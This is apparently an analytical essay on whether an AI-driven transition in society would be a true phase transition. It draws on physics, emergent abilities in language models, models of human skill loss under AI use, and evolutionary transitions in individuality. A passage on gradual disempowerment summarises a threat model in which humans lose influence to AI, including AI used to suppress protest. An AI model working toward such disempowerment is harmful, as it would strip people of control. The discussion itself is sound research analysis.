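The tipping points at *h* = ±0.048 follow from an equation with a single variable. Bose and Ghosh explain that such a system can tip without having many parts, but its boundary is sharp only if nothing disturbs the system and it has unlimited time to settle. Random disturbances blur the boundary. A true phase transition is sharp because the system has a large number of parts, strictly speaking an infinite number.

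*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains why. In a system with random disturbances, the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−Λ*E*), where Λ grows with the size of the system. Let *a* be −0.25 again and *h* be 0.001, so that the positive valley is about 0.001 deeper than the negative one. If Λ is 100, the system is only 1.1 times as likely to be in the positive valley as in the negative one. If Λ is 10,000, it is 22,000 times as likely. Moving *h* from just below zero to just above it therefore shifts almost all the probability from the negative valley to the positive one in a large system, but only a little of it in a small system.

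The phase transition therefore lies at *h* = 0, where the valleys are equally deep, not at the tipping points. Similarly, water's freezing point is 0 °C because ice is the favoured state below that temperature, even though very pure water can stay liquid far below it until disturbed.

No real system has infinitely many parts. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so many that its finite size blurs its boiling point too little to measure. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) notes that most approaches need the infinite limit, that some physicists have developed theories without it, and that most systems have no well-defined limit of this kind. The last point is a problem for applying the idea to a society, because it is unclear what an infinitely large society would be.

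### A large change without a boundary

Water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure, so the boundary between liquid and vapour is a line on a chart of temperature and pressure. The line ends at the critical point, at about 374 °C and 220 times normal atmospheric pressure. Beyond it, water no longer has two distinct phases, which makes it possible to turn liquid water into steam without ever boiling it:

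1. Start with cold water at normal pressure and compress it to 250 times that pressure.
2. Heat it to 400 °C.
3. Lower the pressure back to normal.
4. Let it cool to 110 °C.

The result is ordinary steam, more than a thousand times less dense than the water at the start. The density changes smoothly throughout because the path goes around the end of the line.

Physicists have tried to extend the boundary past the critical point. One candidate is the Widom line, which connects the points where some response of the fluid, such as its compressibility, is largest. *Supercritical Crossover Lines in the Cell Fluid Model* (2024) calls it a "conditional boundary" between liquid-like and gas-like behaviour, and finds that the difference fades far from the critical point. The line's position also depends on which response we choose, whereas a true transition, as *Thermodynamic Crossovers in Supercritical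 Matter* (2026) explains, lies in the same place however we approach it. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the fluid beyond the critical point has three distinct states or just changes gradually.

A big difference between before and after is therefore not evidence of a threshold. Someone in 2050 might find human life as different from life in 2020 as steam is from water, even if history never crossed a boundary. They would have to examine what happened in between to find out whether it did.

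### Emergent abilities in language models

Researchers have already had this kind of argument about AI. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tests, scores stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Under a measure that gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

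Suppose a test requires a ten-digit answer and the model has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others.

| Each digit right | All ten digits right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The second column is the tenth power of the first, and that function is smooth everywhere, so neither column contains a threshold in the physicist's sense. A researcher who counts only perfect answers still sees almost none until the model gets about 80% of the digits right, and then sees a rapid rise. That rise can matter in practice, because an account number with only nine of its ten digits correct is useless.

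Later researchers looked inside the models instead of at their test scores. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) cites the work on small language models, where transitions appear only under special probes and not in the loss curve, the usual record of a model's errors during training. So a badly chosen measure can hide a real transition as well as create the appearance of one.

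*Phase Transitions in Attention* gives a theory of copying, a simple skill, that specifies all three things a phase transition requires. Attention determines how much each earlier word influences a model's next prediction. The control parameter is the amount of training data. One order parameter measures how much attention spreads evenly over all earlier positions, and another measures how much it focuses on the one position the model needs to copy. In a simplified model with "linear" attention, even spreading begins with a continuous transition, and copying then develops through a crossover, which is a smooth but possibly rapid change. With softmax attention, which most language models use, the order parameter for copying jumps.

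Both models learn to copy, so the skill does not determine whether a model crosses a threshold while learning it. A sudden drop in errors does not prove that it crossed one either, because a crossover can also cause a sudden drop. As in physics, the theory's transitions are sharp only for very large systems, and they are smoother in real models.

### An order parameter for civilisation

World output would be a poor order parameter for civilisation because it grows on both sides of any supposed boundary and increases with population. Li and Lu recommend ratios over counts, and one of their tests requires the value within the ordered phase to stay the same as the system gets larger. The share of research decisions that AI makes without a person's approval would fit these criteria better, since it runs from 0 to 1 and a country of any size can have a share of one half.

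But a share can also rise smoothly from 0 to 1. Li and Lu therefore distinguish a threshold that someone draws by hand from one that arises because the number of possible states changes. If the share *S* depends only on outside conditions, such as the price of AI, each price gives one value of *S*, and any boundary is a matter of choice. The situation changes if *S* also depends on itself, for example because organisations hand over decisions more readily once others have done so. One of their equations for such feedback is

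*S* = 1 − e^(−Γ*S*)

where Γ is the strength of the feedback. If Γ is 1 or less, the only solution is *S* = 0. If Γ is 1.1, a second solution appears at 0.18, and if Γ is 1.5, it lies at 0.58. The same equation gives the final size of a simple epidemic in which each case infects Γ others at the start. Nobody has to choose the boundary Γ = 1, because it follows from the feedback. Models of AI adoption and skill loss use feedback of this sort, but whether a real society follows such an equation is a separate question.

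Li and Lu first checked that their procedure could detect a real transition. It estimated the critical temperature of a standard magnet model as 2.256, close to the exact value of 2.269. They then tried their tests on nine quantities from neural networks, including measures of capability, and all nine failed. One seemed to pass at first, but invented data with no transition did about as well. They suspect that only systems with real feedback can pass, and a simple classifier has none. We can therefore infer little about large AI systems or societies from the nine failures, but they show that a plausible measure of capability need not be an order parameter.

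### Recent papers that use the term

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes the singularity as a critical threshold with rapid and fundamental shifts, "similar to phase transitions". Erden makes this comparison in a footnote and doesn't specify an order parameter or a control parameter. Erden's main definition is a period in which major breakthroughs follow one another within extremely short times. This definition is based on speed, which can pass smoothly through any value.

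*Human-AI Coevolution Dynamics* (2026) measures "social intelligence" with an index that combines trust, engagement, attachment and emotional dependency in people's interactions with AI. The index rises slowly, then faster, then more slowly again, and the paper presents this as evidence for developmental phase transitions. But an ordinary S-curve has the same shape and is smooth at every point. The index is also plotted against the progress of the interaction, and unlike a temperature, nobody can hold that at one value to see which state the system settles into.

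Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, multiplies an index of AI autonomy by an index of how deeply AI is built into energy, data and physical systems. A "paradigm transition" occurs when the product exceeds a threshold *τ*. In Nogay's illustrative figures, manufacturing scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and counts as having crossed, while electricity grids score 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.49 and count as near. So *τ* must lie between 0.49 and 0.64, but Nogay gives no value and says that economic and institutional conditions determine it. Crossing *τ* isn't a phase transition, because both indices follow smooth S-curves and nothing in the equations changes at that point. A threshold imposed on smooth curves can still be useful, and Nogay explicitly denies that crossing it is inevitable.

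*The Entangled Veil* (2026), which concerns economic redistribution, comes much closer. Its order parameter is zero when the modelled distribution is uniform and positive when separate clusters form. As a parameter *η* passes a threshold, the order parameter rises from zero roughly as a square root, as in the energy function above. The paper repeats the calculation for four grid sizes to check that the grid does not cause the transition. This establishes a transition in the model, but showing one in a real economy would require other evidence.

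Sandberg raises a similar difficulty for the idea that humanity will merge into a larger system with its own control level. He considers such a transition "undefined" without a detailed model of the subsystems.

### Many people, few laboratories and one history

If the world's 8.3 billion people acted independently, their average behaviour would vary randomly by about 1/90,000 as much as behaviour varies between individuals, which is small enough for a fairly sharp boundary. But if the outcome depends on five AI laboratories, the figure is 45%, and one company's decision could shift the whole result. People who all take advice from the same few AI models do not act independently, so the effective number of independent parts could be falling while the population grows.

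Having many parts doesn't guarantee a threshold either. Krueger and colleagues describe a bundle of fibres under a growing load. When a fibre breaks, the others take on its share. The bundle collapses abruptly if all the fibres are equally strong, but if their strengths vary widely, damage can build up gradually with no single breaking point. Firms and countries differ a great deal in how readily they adopt new technology, which might make their transition gradual too. The threshold also depends on how the parts are connected. In many kinds of network, the threshold for an epidemic falls towards zero as the network grows, so any infection rate can sustain the disease if the network is large enough.

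Physicists can boil water repeatedly, heat it more slowly, and cool it again to check for hysteresis, where it returns by a different path. Nobody can run these tests on civilisation, because its history can't be repeated or reversed. Even a jump is hard to establish, because a change that takes a day and one that takes three months look the same in annual statistics.

Researchers who study social tipping points avoid this problem by comparing many cases. Early studies examined American neighbourhoods that white residents left once the share of black residents passed some level, and found no universal tipping point. According to Krueger and colleagues, later studies found that tipping points differed between cities and depended on racial attitudes, which themselves changed over time. Shallow lakes, which can be stable in either a clear or a murky state, are among the best-documented natural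 examples of two stable states. Yet some researchers find that, over several years, the amount of algae rises in proportion to the nutrients in the water.

Comparing countries or industries could partly make up for the missing repetitions for AI. A researcher could look for a level of AI use above which the order parameter jumps in one industry after another and, where firms withdraw the technology, check whether it falls back at the same level. This pattern would be evidence of a threshold for industries, but it would not show that the world as a whole has one. Since the industries buy their AI from the same few companies, a jump in all of them at once might also only mean that a better model had come out.

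## Tipping points in models of human–AI co-evolution

A tipping point requires feedback, and AI may create feedback by changing the people who use it. Someone who lets an AI write every report may become a worse writer, and then has more reason to use the AI for the next one. Co-evolution here means that AI use changes human skills and institutions, which in turn change which AI people build and use. Several papers from 2026 model this process with equations and look for thresholds.

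### Working alone or with AI

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, describe a large population whose members all do the same kind of task, such as writing or programming. At any moment each person works either alone or with AI, and the payoffs are

- alone: *b*ₕ*s*
- with AI: *b*ₐ − *cx*

Here *s* is the person's own skill, *x* is the share of the population that uses AI, and *b*ₕ and *b*ₐ are the benefits of full skill and of AI. The term *cx* represents crowding. AI-assisted texts tend to resemble one another, so each loses value as more people produce them.

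People who work alone gain skill through practice and approach a maximum of 1. People who use AI lose skill and approach a minimum *η*:

- alone: d*s*/d*t* = *ε*(1 − *s*)
- with AI: d*s*/d*t* = *ε*(*η* − *s*)

where *ε* sets how fast skills change. Now and then each person compares payoffs with someone chosen at random and tends to copy that person's way of working if it pays better. A few people also switch for no particular reason, at a rate *m*.

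In the main example *b*ₕ is 1, *η* is 0, *c* is 0.25 and *m* is 0.002. So *b*ₐ expresses AI's benefit as a fraction of what a fully skilled person earns alone. If it is 0.6, the payoffs are:

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI, and everyone has full skill | 1 | 0.6 |
| Everyone uses AI, and nobody has any skill left | 0 | 0.35 |

In both situations, the more common way of working brings more benefit, so people have no reason to switch. The population is therefore bistable, meaning that with the same technology it can have either high skill and almost no AI use, or almost universal AI use and hardly any skill.

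Skill loss alone does not produce this result. As AI spreads, falling skills make it less attractive to work alone, but crowding makes AI less attractive too. Once skills have settled, the advantage of AI over working alone is

*b*ₐ − *b*ₕ + Γ*x*, with Γ = *b*ₕ(1 − *η*) − *c*

AI use reinforces itself only if Γ is positive. Random switching weakens this reinforcement. Frigerio and colleagues show that two stable states exist for some values of *b*ₐ if and only if Γ > 8*m*. In the example, Γ is 0.75 and 8*m* is 0.016, so the condition is met.

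### The jump and the way back

If AI slowly becomes more useful in this model, only about 5% of people use it by the time *b*ₐ reaches 0.925. At that value the low-adoption state disappears, adoption climbs above 99%, and average skill falls from 0.95 to almost zero. Even if *b*ₐ then drops to 0.5, nearly everyone keeps using AI, because people who have lost their skills would earn little without it. Adoption collapses only when *b*ₐ falls below 0.325.

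When *b*ₐ is between 0.325 and 0.925, the outcome depends on a population's history, including its average skill as well as its level of AI adoption. At *b*ₐ = 0.6, the unstable balance point lies at 53% adoption and an average skill of 0.47. Two populations could both start near 53% adoption, and the more skilled one could return to working alone while the other moved towards using AI.

Without random switching, fully skilled people start to leave unaided work when the payoff from using AI exceeds 1. People with no skill return to unaided work only when the payoff from using AI in a crowded market is negative, which happens when *b*ₐ is below 0.25. Random switching narrows the range between these two limits to 0.325–0.925.

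Frigerio and colleagues chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, not as a forecast. The figures also assume that people who work alone are only as skilled as the average person. But they practise more, so the general decline in skill affects them less and they have less reason to give up working alone. This effect divides the skill term in Γ by 1 + *ρ*, where *ρ* is the speed at which skills change relative to the speed at which people change their way of working. When *ρ* is about 1, the tipping points move to 0.79 and 0.96, and a simulation of 4,000 individuals gives roughly the same values. When *ρ* is above 2.76, the tipping points disappear.

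For example, if an unpractised skill halves in a month, the tipping points vanish once people keep to one way of working for about four months, measured as the time after which someone's present choice no longer helps to predict later ones. Whether a threshold exists can therefore depend on how often people reconsider their habits.

Other parameters matter as much. In the simple version of the model, the range would also shrink to 0.79–0.96 if half of a person's skill survived constant AI use. With *ρ* at 1, making AI output more varied by reducing *c* from 0.25 to 0.10 lowers the lower tipping point from 0.79 to 0.65 but hardly moves the upper one. Widespread use then becomes harder to reverse, although it starts at almost the same point.

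Average skill is also a poor order parameter when *ρ* is large. In one set of simulations, about 40% of people use AI and average skill is about 0.6. If people switch often, most have a skill close to that average, but if they rarely switch, the population splits into experts and people who can do little without AI.

The AI systems never change in this model, so it describes how people choose to work but not which AI they build. If AI kept improving, *b*ₐ would keep rising, and the lower tipping point would matter only if something later made AI more expensive or less useful.

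### A steep slope near 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, report a critical level of AI capability beyond which human skill "collapses abruptly". They describe human skill *H* and the share *D* of tasks that people delegate to AI with two equations:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

The equation for skill rests on three assumptions: learning builds on existing skill, it requires practice, and disuse causes forgetting. The constant *ε*, here 0.01, lets people slowly relearn a skill they have lost completely. In the equation for delegation, people delegate more when AI's capability *K* exceeds their own skill and when others delegate. The remaining constants set the speeds of learning, forgetting, adoption and imitation.

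Park and colleagues put the critical capability *K** at about 0.85, but the equations contain no threshold there. For every *K* below 1, both full skill with no delegation and zero skill with full delegation are stable. The skilled state loses stability only at *K* = 1.

The figure of 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation and 50 runs for each value of *K*. Final skill averaged more than 0.80 for *K* below 0.80, then 0.59 at 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. *K** is the value of *K* at which average final skill falls most steeply.

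Every smooth curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 has a steepest point, so a steep slope does not amount to a transition. When Park and colleagues varied the parameters, *K** stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92. The steep part therefore moves only a little, but this test could not have shown that there is no threshold.

They attribute the early collapse to random disturbances that push people out of the skilled state before *K* reaches 1. If so, the value of *K* at which the collapse occurs depends on how strong the disturbances are and how long the simulation runs. Every run also began with skill near 0.8 and delegation near 0.1, and the starting point affects the outcome when there are two stable states. Simulations with more people, longer runs and other starting points could show whether the slope sharpens into a jump and whether it stays near 0.85.

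To place real systems on the scale, Park and colleagues divided AI scores by those of human experts on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, then averaged the four ratios. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57 and GPT-4 scored 0.86, so a single release in March 2023 would have crossed the 0.85 threshold. But a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result reduces its average to 0.83, below that threshold. Each ratio is also capped at 1, the only value at which the equations do have a threshold, so the scale cannot show AI passing it. The 0.85 is not comparable with Frigerio's 0.925, because one is a ratio of test scores and the other a ratio of payoffs.

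The paper's largest data set is 102 average mathematics scores from the international PISA school tests, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The skill equation, using internet use as a proxy for delegation and three adjustable constants, fits these scores well (*R*² = 0.946). However, this fit takes delegation from the data and so leaves out the feedback that would create a tipping point. Internet use is also a rough proxy for AI use, and much of the decline in scores came after 2018. The average across developed countries fell from 500 to 489 between 2003 and 2018, then to 472 by 2022, after the pandemic had disrupted schooling. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the existence of a threshold, and they call *K** a hypothesis.

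### Experiments on skill loss

Both models assume that AI users lose skills they already have. Most experiments measure only how well people perform shortly after AI help stops.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 people a series of fraction problems and randomly assigned 191 of them an AI assistant, which would supply a solution if someone just typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. The people who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily. Random assignment makes this good evidence of an immediate effect, but the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

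In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on later unaided mathematics exams than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. The comparison group was learning the same material, so the AI users may have learned less rather than lost skills they already had.

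Park and colleagues also interpret students' better results with hints as a sign that skill recovers if people keep practising. But those students used a different tool from the start, so the experiment did not test recovery.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI, and varied the cost of asking for help. People asked more often when the cost was lower, and those who asked did worse once the AI was removed. The researchers did not control who asked, so part of the difference could reflect the kind of person who asks for help. They tried to allow for this by estimating each person's initial ability, and found that people who reasoned more for themselves improved more.

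The evidence is mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this literature and cites a randomized experiment in which programmers using AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library, but also a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss. The review concludes that such results alone do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

The best evidence about established skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). But the study did not assign doctors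 or patients at random, so a change in the patient mix could explain some of the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use, and counted how many found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
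| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate, although it overlaps the Polish interval and the studies counted different things. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Further training could have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors.

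The difference matters for the models because Park and colleagues calculated a forgetting rate of 2% a week from the Polish result, whereas the Norwegian one would suggest a rate near zero. These experiments also do not test the other half of the feedback loop, in which people who have lost skill then choose AI more often. A longer experiment could let people choose for several months whether to use AI, test them regularly without it, and then take it away and measure how quickly their skill returns.

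### When AI depends on people

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) let the AI change too. In their model, the types of AI system that produce the most copies become the most common. A share *f* of the systems of each type helps people. Helping uses a fraction *c* of the resources that a system could have used for copying. In each generation, a failure hits all the systems at once with probability *p*. People then restore some of them, favouring the helpful ones.

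If people always recognise the helpful systems and offer no other reward, selection favours the share

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*h*

where *h* is the ability of AI systems to restore themselves, relative to people's ability to restore them. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.05, 40% of systems help people when *h* is 0, and none do once *h* exceeds 0.41. Recognition matters as well. Even if AI cannot restore itself at all, helpfulness disappears unless people judge systems correctly at least 78% of the time.

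Suppose the human population can keep growing alongside a very large AI population only if at least 30% of AI systems are helpful. Then *h* must stay below 0.10. If *h* is between 0.10 and 0.41, AI still does some good, but the human population eventually shrinks towards zero, provided that the AI population could outgrow it without human help.

These conditions could serve as a definition, but they are hard to apply. The required 30% is invented. To calculate a real figure, researchers would need to know how much helpful and harmful AI activity changes human population growth, which nobody has measured.

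If a larger human population can restore more systems, the model also contains a feedback loop. Human growth makes AI more helpful, which supports further growth, and decline can reinforce itself in the same way. Once the helpful share rises above the required level, the human population keeps growing. If the share starts below that level, chance failures can determine whether it ever reaches it. But if AI cannot restore itself at all, it cannot drive humanity to extinction, because its own numbers would fall as people became unable to repair it.

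### Decline without a visible threshold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any jump in AI's abilities. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles more cheaply, that need disappears, and competition puts pressure on any company or country that holds back from using it.

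Losses in one area can then spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. If a government supports the displaced workers, they rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

Human influence could decline smoothly, and the usual statistics might improve as it does. For example, people could become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before automation is complete. They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions. But they note that there is often no outside standard for how well a society serves its members, and they leave possible tipping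 points as an open research question.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it consists mostly of analogies. According to the paper's own figures, labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century, despite many waves of automation. The paper predicts that AI will be different because it could replace nearly all human thinking, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks.

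Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that speeds up the decline. People who expect to lose their jobs or their vote may organise against AI, and conflict could slow, reverse or redirect the process. He proposes the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. Such a change could happen even if the technological threshold were never reached, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

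This is a fair criticism of any account that treats the decline as automatic, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that AI could help states predict and suppress protest, and that people lose bargaining power as their work becomes less necessary. Both sides could be right if resistance is effective early on but futile later.

### Points of no return

A point of no return is the last moment at which a stated group, with the means available to it, could still return a system to a stated condition within a stated time. That moment can change with the group, the means, the condition or the time allowed. For example, a skill that one company can no longer recover within a year might still be recoverable by a whole country within twenty years.

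Hysteresis means only that a change reverses at a different threshold from the one that triggered it. In Frigerio's main example, people can always relearn their skills, and AI use falls again if the benefit *b*ₐ drops below 0.325. Suppose *b*ₐ has reached 0.95 and a government wants to restore unaided work by taxing AI. A tax of 0.7 would succeed by lowering *b*ₐ to 0.25. If the government could enforce a tax of at most 0.5, *b*ₐ would stay at 0.45 and nearly everyone would go on using AI. The population would then have passed a point of no return for a government with only that tool, although the equations are the same in both cases. A different tool could make a return possible. If AI products preserved half of their users' skill, the lower tipping point would rise to 0.79, and a tax of 0.2 would be enough.

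Slow recovery is also different from no recovery. With the values *α* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01 used by Park and colleagues, their equation gives about 92 time steps for a skill to climb from zero to half its full level without AI. They report about 2,000 steps, and claim that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries to regain it. The larger figure equals 1/(*αε*), which doesn't account for learning speeding up as skill returns. A sensitivity test in the same paper gives a recovery time of 78 steps.

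A point of no return can pass without any visible change. Suppose that 60% of an economy depends on human work and that this share falls by two percentage points a year. People can force a change of course only while the share is at least 30%, and any measure takes five years to work. The share reaches 30% after 15 years, so the last chance to act comes after 10 years, when the share is still 40%. Because the share falls at the same rate before and after year 10, a graph of it would not show when that chance passed.

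People looking for the tipping point might still miss it, because it depends on what would happen if they tried to go back. Until someone tries, a society that could go back may look the same as one that couldn't. Wu and colleagues found that performance with AI leads to overestimates of how well people do without it, so it gives little warning.

An organisation can find out more by switching its AI off for a week and checking whether the work still gets done. Such drills might also help preserve its ability to go back to working without AI. In Park and colleagues' simulations with *K* at 0.9, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31.

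## A threshold where humans and AI become one evolutionary unit

Even people who could no longer do without AI would still have children without its help. Some biologists ask whether that could change too, through a major evolutionary transition, in which formerly independent units come to reproduce only as parts of a larger one. Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines would not necessarily be such a transition. A brain implant could make someone far more intelligent, but if their children were born without it, evolution would still act on humans alone.

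### What biologists require

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They included changes in how living things store and pass on information, such as the origin of language, as well as new levels of organisation. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, explains that later biologists developed a narrower theory, which covers only transitions that produce a new kind of individual. Genes joined into chromosomes in this way, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. Biologists look for four things:

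1. The parts can no longer reproduce alone.
2. They divide the labour, often so that only some of them reproduce.
3. Something keeps conflict between them in check.
4. Natural selection acts on the whole. The wholes must differ from one another, leave offspring that resemble them, and leave more or fewer offspring because of their differences.

The fourth criterion rules out most human groups. A football team divides labour and punishes selfish players, but it does not produce offspring teams.

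### Mitochondria, honeybees and lichens

Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, meet all four criteria. They descend from free-living bacteria that joined with another microbe, an archaeon, roughly two billion years ago. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, and the cell's nucleus holds the instructions for nearly all the proteins they need. They can't live outside the cell, and the cell passes them on when it divides.

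Conflict between mitochondria and their hosts is rare because most animals and plants inherit mitochondria from only one parent. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) notes that if both parents passed them on, nothing would stop harmful mitochondrial mutations from spreading. Some conflict still remains. In certain plants, mitochondrial genes prevent pollen production, but the mitochondria are still passed on through seeds.

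The merger marks a difference in kind, because two populations reproduced separately before it and only one did afterwards. But it was slow, so probably no single generation was the first to count as one organism. A genetic study described in Science Media Centre Spain's *A Spanish study published in Nature reimagines the origin of our cells* suggests that the merger took hundreds of thousands of years and involved at least two other kinds of bacteria.

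Honeybee colonies are a harder case because each worker is a complete animal with its own ovaries. The queen lays almost all the eggs and the workers do everything else, so neither can start a colony alone. A colony reproduces when the old queen flies off with thousands of workers and a daughter takes over the nest. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers eat most of these eggs. Only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. If the queen dies and the colony cannot replace her, many workers begin to lay. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that conflict over replacing the founding queen goes back to the origin of insect societies.

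Close dependence does not always lead to a merger. A lichen is a partnership between a fungus, which builds the body, and an alga or a cyanobacterium, which makes sugar from sunlight. Many lichens shed tiny grains that contain both partners, so the offspring inherit the combination. But the fungus can also release spores that have to find a new partner, and some of the algae can live on their own. Lichens have existed for at least 400 million years, and the partners in some of them can still separate.

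### Metasystems and the global superorganism

The cybernetician Valentin Turchin used a looser criterion, which doesn't require anything to reproduce. In his metasystem transition, separate systems come under a new, higher level of control. According to Sandberg, the control is rudimentary at first and mainly coordinates the parts, which then specialise as the control becomes more effective. Five workshops that agree to work under one manager would meet the definition, so metasystem transitions must be very common.

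Francis Heylighen, another cybernetician, predicted that such changes would produce a global superorganism in a fairly short time. He argued that scarce resources reward doing more with less, and that people build on solutions that others have left in a shared medium, which also helps them improve the medium. Heylighen compared this process to a model in which population *N* and technology *T* reinforce each other:

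d*N*/d*t* = *a*(*bT* − *N*)*N* and d*T*/d*t* = *cNT*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The result is hyperbolic growth. Heylighen explained the slowdown in population growth since the 1970s as a shift to having fewer children and investing more in each.

However, the equations don't include organisation, so they give the same curve whether humanity forms one superorganism or 200 rival states. This makes Sandberg's objection that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of the parts very damaging. Such a model would have to specify, for example, which decisions countries and companies give up and what stops them from taking those decisions back. Sandberg also asks whether similar conditions would lead to similar forms of organisation. If they wouldn't, we could not tell in advance what to look for.

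Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, also describe society as a superorganism, but they regard its development as a continuous transition that began with toolmaking about 2.5 million years ago. Their account therefore implies no threshold in this century.

A global superorganism would also fail the biologists' fourth criterion, because there would be only one. Nejad Kourki cites the biologist Daniel McShea, who distinguishes selection for lasting longer, for growing larger and for leaving more offspring. McShea holds that only selection for leaving more offspring produces the complex adaptations of a true individual. A worldwide system could last and grow, but it would have no offspring and no rivals of its own kind.

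### Rainey and Hochberg's proposal

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg applied the theory to AI in an opinion piece in *PNAS* in September 2025. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Bownds (2025) quotes their starting point, a worldwide AI system that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function". Rainey and Hochberg think competition could favour systems that persist and coordinate people, and that such a system would both learn from people and shape them.

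Rainey and Hochberg expect several of the criteria to be met through a division of labour, in which people would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Growing dependence would also make it harder for people to manage without AI. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs, including AI's influence on people's choice of partner and a feedback loop in which people train AI and AI changes their behaviour. It gives no measurements of these effects and presents the idea as speculative. According to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg also find it hard to predict whether the transition would be adaptive.

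The difficulty is the word "nonreplicating". If the AI does not reproduce and the combination of AI and people does not either, selection has no population of combinations to act on. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, largely accepts this point. He distinguishes three routes:

- Persistent AI, such as today's language models, changes the conditions under which people evolve. Without reproduction of the human–AI combination, it stays largely outside full individuality.
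- Replicating AI forms evolving lineages of its own, which could then become partners of humans, as bacteria became partners of the archaeon.
- Inherited AI passes from parents to children, so that each family's combination of people and AI has descendants.

Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate. In 2023, he had described how it could work. A law would require everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents, shaped by years of use, onto a device for each of their children. Nobody would need to alter human genes. The law would be what he calls a scaffold, an outside condition that makes a group reproduce as a unit before it can do so by itself.

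An experiment in the same paper illustrates scaffolding. The researchers put a mixture of red and green bacteria into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and used samples from each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both colours survived.

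The experiment shows that an outside rule can make selection on groups stronger than selection on their members, but not that the groups could stay stable without the rule. The evidence for that comes from mathematical models, in which the two types evolved interactions that kept the mixture stable after the rule was removed. Bacteria also go through many generations between rounds, so such interactions have far more chances to evolve in them than in human families.

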